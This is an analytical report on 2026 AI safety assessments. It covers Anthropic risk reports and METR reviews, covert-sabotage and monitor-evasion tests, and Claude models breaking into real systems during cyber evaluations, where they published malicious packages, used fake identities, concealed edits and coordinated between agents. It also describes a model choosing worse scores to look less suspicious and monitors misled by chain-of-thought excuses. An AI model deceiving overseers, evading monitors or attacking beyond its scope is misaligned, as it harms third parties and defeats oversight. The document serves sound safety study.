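Behavioural tests are meant to cover part of this gap. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and must complete both without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never managed this while writing out long reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of cases. In another test, an AI investigator tries to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably withhold it. Anthropic infers that a model with a consistent hidden goal would probably have accidentally revealed some sign of it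 during the assessment.

Anthropic acknowledges this inference's two main weaknesses. The tests put the secret in the prompt, where it may be harder to keep than a goal the model acquired in training. A model might also deliberately do badly on the tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but in one test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good results and chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious.

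Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models it deliberately made misaligned. Its audits found the problem in three exercises but missed it in the fourth and most recent. In that exercise, the model inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which one harmful goal affects the model's behavior in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. Its audits are better suited to finding the coherent kind, which it considers more dangerous. It adds that its monitoring caught the bugs and that its staff did not use models in the way that triggered them. The introduction of a new tool could quickly change how staff use the models.

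### What use inside the company revealed

Anthropic mainly addresses evaluation awareness by watching the model do real work for the company's own staff. This evidence is valuable, but to collect it the company has to accept some of the risk it is trying to measure.

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving Mythos Preview to staff, the first time it had done so. An early version passed and went into wide internal use on 24 February, according to the model's system card. The most worrying behaviour appeared in complex internal work, not in the tests. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how much risk the model posed when staff first began using it.

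The company responded by adding training tasks that penalised such behaviour. To avoid just teaching the model to pass its tests, it made these tasks different from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. All the severe incidents it observed involved versions that predated its most effective changes. This is encouraging, but by April staff had had much less time to find problems in the later versions.

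### What researchers found inside the model

Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's activations during some of this misbehaviour and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. In one case the model covered up a workaround for missing permissions, and in another it covered up its access to the correct answer.

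The readings suggest that the model represented its own actions as concealment, which someone who had only its chain of thought might have missed. A concealment feature can also be active because the text is about concealment, but that explanation is weaker here because the model's actions included a cover-up.

The finding weakens Anthropic's argument less than it might seem, because Anthropic already had little confidence that models report their reasoning completely. Its argument relies on the weaker claim that a model cannot carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Leaving an awkward fact out of a summary takes very little reasoning, while planning months of sabotage would presumably take much more. The claim will become less reassuring if later models can do more reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey has since reported of Mythos 5.2.

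Interpretability plays only a small part in the argument. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models, after reaching its conclusion about them on other grounds. It uses internal methods more to check for evaluation awareness. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The researchers did not use this suppression in their most realistic tests, and they have no direct evidence that it would expose a model that behaved well only when tested.

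This caution seems right. Auditors using natural language autoencoders usually missed even a planted goal, so failing to find one in Mythos Preview would have been weak evidence that it had none. The concealment finding is much more informative because the researchers knew which episodes to examine.

### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

Anthropic says Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of its models so far. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients may face more danger overall because they hire the guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places.

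Alignment scores mostly measure how often a model misbehaves in comparable situations. Risk also depends on how much work people give the model, how closely they watch it, and how much damage one failure can do. Suppose an old model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks, and staff give it 100,000 tasks, resulting in 10 incidents. A new model does so only once in 50,000 tasks, but staff trust it more and so give it two million, resulting in 40 incidents. If the new model is also better at hacking, each incident may do more harm.

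Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. A good alignment result can therefore increase risk, because people may rely on the model more. The company could prevent this by keeping the old restrictions, but then it would lose much of the benefit of a better model.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had more doubts about Anthropic's reasoning than about this conclusion. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks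 without a major incident.

Nobody has that kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a new model, and there was less of it for Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on automated research. The worry is that AI could speed up research, including AI research, faster than anyone can manage the consequences. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

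METR again agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of automated research supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that none of this applies to Mythos Preview, since the February report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) restructures the argument as eight numbered claims and lists its limitations, the first being that models may be better at covert action than the company believes. This makes the reasoning easier to examine. Anthropic calls an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", for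 example, but the four supporting claims use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are unlikely to fail together, but a model that hid its goals well enough could defeat at least two of these, the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment.

METR reviewed that section in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

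The dispute was partly about wording. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But a public reader would have concluded that the speedup was below a factor of 2, while the company's staff were unsure.

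### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

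OpenAI appears to have treated worse behaviour as enough reason not to release the model. Under Anthropic's method, a model could behave worse than its predecessor and still pass if the total risk stayed very low. It could also fail despite behaving better, because people were going to trust it with much more. Anthropic's method is more relevant to catastrophe, but a company under commercial pressure may find it easier to argue its way past an overall judgement than past a test that the new model clearly did worse on than the old one.

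The cancellation also weakens the argument from earlier models. GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before, never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's published test of that behaviour. If the next version in the series could be worse at respecting limits, one Claude model's good record is only modest evidence about its successor.

The tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra because its misbehaviour was visible, but they might have missed a model that behaved well until after release. A company that cancels a public release could also still use the model internally, and Anthropic's six pathways all begin with internal use.

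### Which premises outsiders can check

Some premises of the April argument are much easier to check than others:

| Premise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Earlier models showed no dangerous goals in wide use | How released models behave in public, but not the company's internal records |
| Training did not reward dangerous behaviour | Very little, because the tasks and data are private |
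| The model is poor at covert action | Published scores, though one of the two main tests is private and most people could not use the model |
| Audits would find a consistent hidden goal | The auditing methods, by trying them on other models |
| Internal readings gave no cause for greater concern | Published results only, because the readings require access to the model's activations |

To protect its intellectual property, Anthropic removed several passages on training. It removed others for safety, including details of weaknesses in its monitoring that future models might otherwise learn from their training data. The safety reason is a good one, because publishing everything would probably make the company less safe. But the removals mean that a reader who wants to test the argument must rely on someone with privileged access.

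Anthropic shares the removed passages with its technical staff and with some external reviewers, whom it asks whether the cuts were appropriate. METR received five such passages when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. Reviewers' freedom to publish has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

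Anthropic cut much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could say where a cut mattered, but not what had been removed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

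On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This should let METR test premises about training and internal use that it previously had to take largely from the company's reports. Everyone else will still rely on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's willingness to keep giving METR access.

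## The 2026 intrusions by Claude models

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents while Anthropic was testing their hacking ability. In late July, Claude Mythos 5 also targeted real people during a separate test by UK AISI. Nobody running these tests intended a real attack, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic then investigated why the models had done it, using chains of thought, interpretability tools and reruns of the transcripts.

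### Four exercises connected to the internet

All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but the exercise machines had a live connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. No prompt specified which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the classifiers that restrict Claude Fable.

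Anthropic began reviewing its test runs only after OpenAI reported, on 21 July, that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's review began two days later, covered 141,006 runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic missed a batch of runs that contained the January incident, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

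| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It ran out of tokens |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
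| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one unrelated system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It looked for a way in through public software | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

The Opus 4.6 incident reverses the usual worry that a model will resist shutdown. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end the session, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. It tried seven more times. Anthropic later gave the internal research model a working way to quit, promised it no penalty for quitting, and replayed its run from the point where its target disappeared. The model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began later, after the model had started debating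 whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. A working exit is easy to add, but it seems to help most before the model has found something else to try.

### What Mythos 5 did

Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run. It decided to solve the exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and expected the fictional company to install it. Opening a PyPI account took most of the session, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed in order to register.

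Before it had an account, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay" if this was the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated. One reason was that the systems it reached showed the date as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging even though the date was correct.

The package ran on 15 machines before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One machine leaked its owner's login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model's reasoning described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

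### The July account and the September account

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic based this account on the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation.

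Anthropic withdrew that account in September. It said it had hurried to disclose the incidents and had been too quick to treat what Claude wrote about its beliefs as evidence of what Claude believed. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

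The July account had also described the behaviour of the internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the original outcome seems to have been mostly luck. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

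### Whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified three outputs (about 1 per cent) as real, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the other 27 per cent were real.

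The comparison is a little unfair to the original model. The copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore, and they had not read the operator's false statement that there was no internet access. The original had read it, and we generally want an agent to trust its operator.

But a false prompt can justify only so much. Suppose the model began 99 per cent certain that it was in a simulation, and that each output was just twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulated one. After *n* independent outputs, the odds that the internet was real would be

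2^*n* : 99

Seven outputs would raise the probability that the internet was real to 56 per cent, and ten would raise it to 91 per cent. The run contained nearly 1,900 actions. The outputs were not really independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would explain all of them. Still, the model should have judged it increasingly unlikely that anyone had built such a replica for one exercise.

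Its stated doubts moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to uploading the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. The share fell to around 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the transcript into a summary for the second time. This suggests that something in the accumulated transcript was suppressing the doubts, although the first summary had no similar effect.

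The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note, doing so in 27 per cent of those answers compared with 13 per cent of ordinary ones. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. In 7 per cent, it stopped or reduced what it was doing.

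### Rerunning the transcripts with changes

Resampling shows which information would have changed the outcome. Researchers cut the transcript off at some point, edit what remains, and let the model continue from there. Another model simulates the tool outputs, so nothing reaches the internet. The researchers then compare how often the model continues the intrusion with and without the edit.

Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but about 45 per cent of continuations still went outside the exercise, almost the same share as before. Anthropic then added a line stating that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With that line,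 the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

The model therefore gave some weight to whether its targets were real, but it behaved as though it had to be certain they were before it would stop. An honest mistake about the simulation would explain why it began, but someone who sees even a 5 per cent chance of attacking an innocent company has good reason to check. Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically, while the internal research model did so over about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and reached the wrong answer.

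Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended heavily on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. An instruction that loses half its effect in three turns is a poor way to control agents that work unsupervised for 10 to 34 hours, as these did. However, the reruns began in the middle of harmful behaviour, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern already in the transcript. An agent given the same reminder at the start might respond differently.

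Explicit prohibitions changed Opus 4.7's behaviour more than evidence that its target was real. The model recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In an unedited rerun, it interacted with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real lowered this only to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered it to 23 per cent, and the remaining interactions were mostly harmless reading of pages. A firm prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

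Such results are useful because a developer can act on them without deciding what a model believes. For Opus 4.7, the remedy is to state who has authorised what. Mythos 5 is harder to correct because it could recite the relevant consideration and still carry on.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic also ran natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the transcript. At 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's description of the activations indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA's description referred to a real one.

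Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the typical activation before a particular word. Its scores for words such as "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in a comparison set.

Both results are consistent with doubts that the model did not write down, but Anthropic calls them only weakly suggestive. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and the template lens gives scores for single words. The transcript was also full of real web addresses and services, so an NLA might have produced the 44 readings by describing these as real, whatever the model had concluded. It would help to know how often NLAs give this reading when a model is working in a realistic simulation.

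The readings of the model's answers to questions are ambiguous for another reason. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, NLAs repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example by building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the description could be an accurate summary of the text without being evidence of a hidden motive.

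Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is defensible even though the chain of thought misled the company in July, because people know some of the ways written reasoning can mislead and are less familiar with the errors of the newer tools. Anthropic is less certain about resampling than about the model's own statements. But resampling seems to be better evidence of what would have stopped the model, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

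### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Biased reasoning also weakened the AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, a safeguard that Anthropic relies on in its risk reports. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

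Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not work in every case. The same system would have caught the internal research model's intrusion, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch both kinds of case, though it would cost more. The model that misled the monitor did not need to intend to deceive anyone, because an excuse it produced for its own use was enough.

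Other safeguards would have done better. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic examined closely, but testers turn them off because they would also block the exercises themselves. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before an agent takes it, would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and these reliably catch the behaviour.

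### Replications and the newer models

A handful of incidents is too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions. One set had faulty capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Another had ordinary coding tasks that the model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in.

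| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a faulty exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the faulty exercises, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had broken into real systems. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that the models are steadily improving. The sandbox results look more like a trend. Anthropic says Mythos 5 performed worst across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often.

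The rates mean little, because an AI auditor was trying to bring out misbehaviour and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with such an impossible task. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, they had first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They could have reached that conclusion through biased reasoning, or they could have fairly inferred it from a clumsy simulation. Better measurement cannot easily remove this problem, because a test that harms nobody has to be a simulation, and the question is what the model does outside one.

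Anthropic found no single cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure on them. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

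In a later experiment, Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A partly trained Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Further training with more alignment tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that such tasks help, but biased reasoning cannot fully explain the harmful actions, because Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on that scale yet took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the faulty exercises. Presumably Mythos 5 was also more reckless or more persistent.

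### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' classifiers off. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

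In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It noted that in several cases human vigilance, not any technical barrier, narrowly prevented success.

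This was in some ways worse than the four Anthropic incidents, even though it did less damage, because UK AISI found something close to both coordination between agents and attempts to conceal evidence. Anthropic found neither in its four incidents. No one had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt led them to think no permitted solution existed, but some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

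Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for UK AISI with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

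Anthropic had found that one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while UK AISI put its additions in a long summary that also contained the model's old plan. That would fit the finding that scope reminders quickly lose their effect.

Models other than Mythos 5 also acted against their own answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models, all of them Claude. Even so, the result is unusually direct evidence for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection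 to safety questionnaires, because the same model, given the same information, answered correctly but still acted wrongly.

Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. Both explanations could be true, and the replays cannot separate their effects.

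### What failed

Anthropic's four incidents began with an ordinary containment failure. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Someone needed to check every route to the internet before the tests began, and live monitoring of the runs would have exposed the mistake sooner. A prompt that listed the permitted systems would probably have helped too, with almost no extra effort, and none of these measures requires progress in AI research.

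Isolation would also have prevented UK AISI's incident, but it would have made the test less realistic than its testers wanted. They are now building finer controls on what their agents can reach. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw, and it is impractical for a deployed agent whose job requires the internet. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is the right standard for a test, but a very demanding one for ordinary work.

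Once containment had failed, the remaining protection was the models' own disposition to respect limits, and that failed too. This was partly a failure of reliability, since the models misjudged their situation and behaved differently when an exercise broke in a way that Anthropic had never tested. But Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 could both say what they should have done when someone asked the right question. They did not reliably act on that judgement, and better knowledge alone would not fix this.

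Explanation methods did not provide a useful warning of the intrusions, but they were moderately successful in diagnosing them afterwards. The chain of thought misled both Anthropic's first investigation and its monitor, and the readings of the models' internals came too late and were too ambiguous to be conclusive. Yet within about six weeks of its first disclosure, Anthropic had identified edits that reliably changed the behaviour and a kind of training that reduced it. This work was easier because the models wrote out so much of their reasoning. Investigators would have had much less evidence from a model that could plan the same attack without writing its reasoning down.

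So far, most of this analysis comes from the developer. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on any of these incidents by early December 2026, and its November review was about automated research.

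### How far this was from a catastrophe

The damage was far from catastrophic. The worst effect Anthropic identified was access to several hundred rows of one company's data. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. None tried to copy itself out of Anthropic's control. All of them were working on tasks that told them to attack something, and they lacked the safeguards that customers' models have.

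The frequency is much harder to judge. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of UK AISI's runs. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. The gap between them mostly shows how much the rate depends on the task, the model and its access.

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. These incidents are evidence mainly about the last two. To finish a task, models did harmful things that nobody wanted, and people gave them the opportunity by accident or as a calculated risk. The models lacked the capability to turn a small intrusion into a large and lasting one, but capability is the condition that developers are increasing fastest.

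Only the internal research model stopped its own attack, and it rarely did so again in the reruns. The other attacks ended because a budget ran out, a target stopped responding or a session expired. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

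## Trustworthy-AI rules and rules on catastrophic risk

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the 2026 intrusions themselves. Lawyers disagree about how far European law covers such incidents. The EU AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, contains two largely separate sets of rules. One turns principles of trustworthy AI into legal duties for systems that affect people in sensitive areas such as hiring. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models and the large-scale harm they might cause.

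### From ethics guidelines to legal duties

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for trustworthy AI. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) describes them as the basis of the AI Act. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. Transparency, oversight and robustness each have a clear counterpart in the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

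Article 13 of the Act requires the developer of a system (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system that cannot explain its output can still meet this requirement.

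Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The article does not mention systems that might resist being stopped. This omission is harmless for a hiring tool, which cannot interfere with the button, but Soares and colleagues could not find a way to guarantee that such a button would work on an agent with goals.

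The overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An employee who has 40 seconds to review each rejected applicant will probably accept most of the tool's decisions, even after training on automation bias.

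*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The choice of benchmark could matter a lot, since Ren and colleagues found that some robustness tests mostly measure general capability.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the postponement of many high-risk duties the amendment's most significant change. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety law.

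### Duties for the most capable models

The second set of rules has applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

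Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not explicitly require robustness, though the adversarial testing it mandates should reveal some robustness failures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles.

*Recital 110* in the Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks, including problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, help with weapons development, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination and disinformation. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, so the Act counts risks well below the level of a global catastrophe as systemic. The recital also lists model reliability, fairness and security among the things that influence systemic risk, which is one of the few places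 where the Act connects its two sets of rules.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

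Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider that signs the Code defines tiers for systemic risks, decides what level is acceptable, and states which safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Before releasing a model, it runs a full assessment, and if the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also runs lighter checks throughout development.

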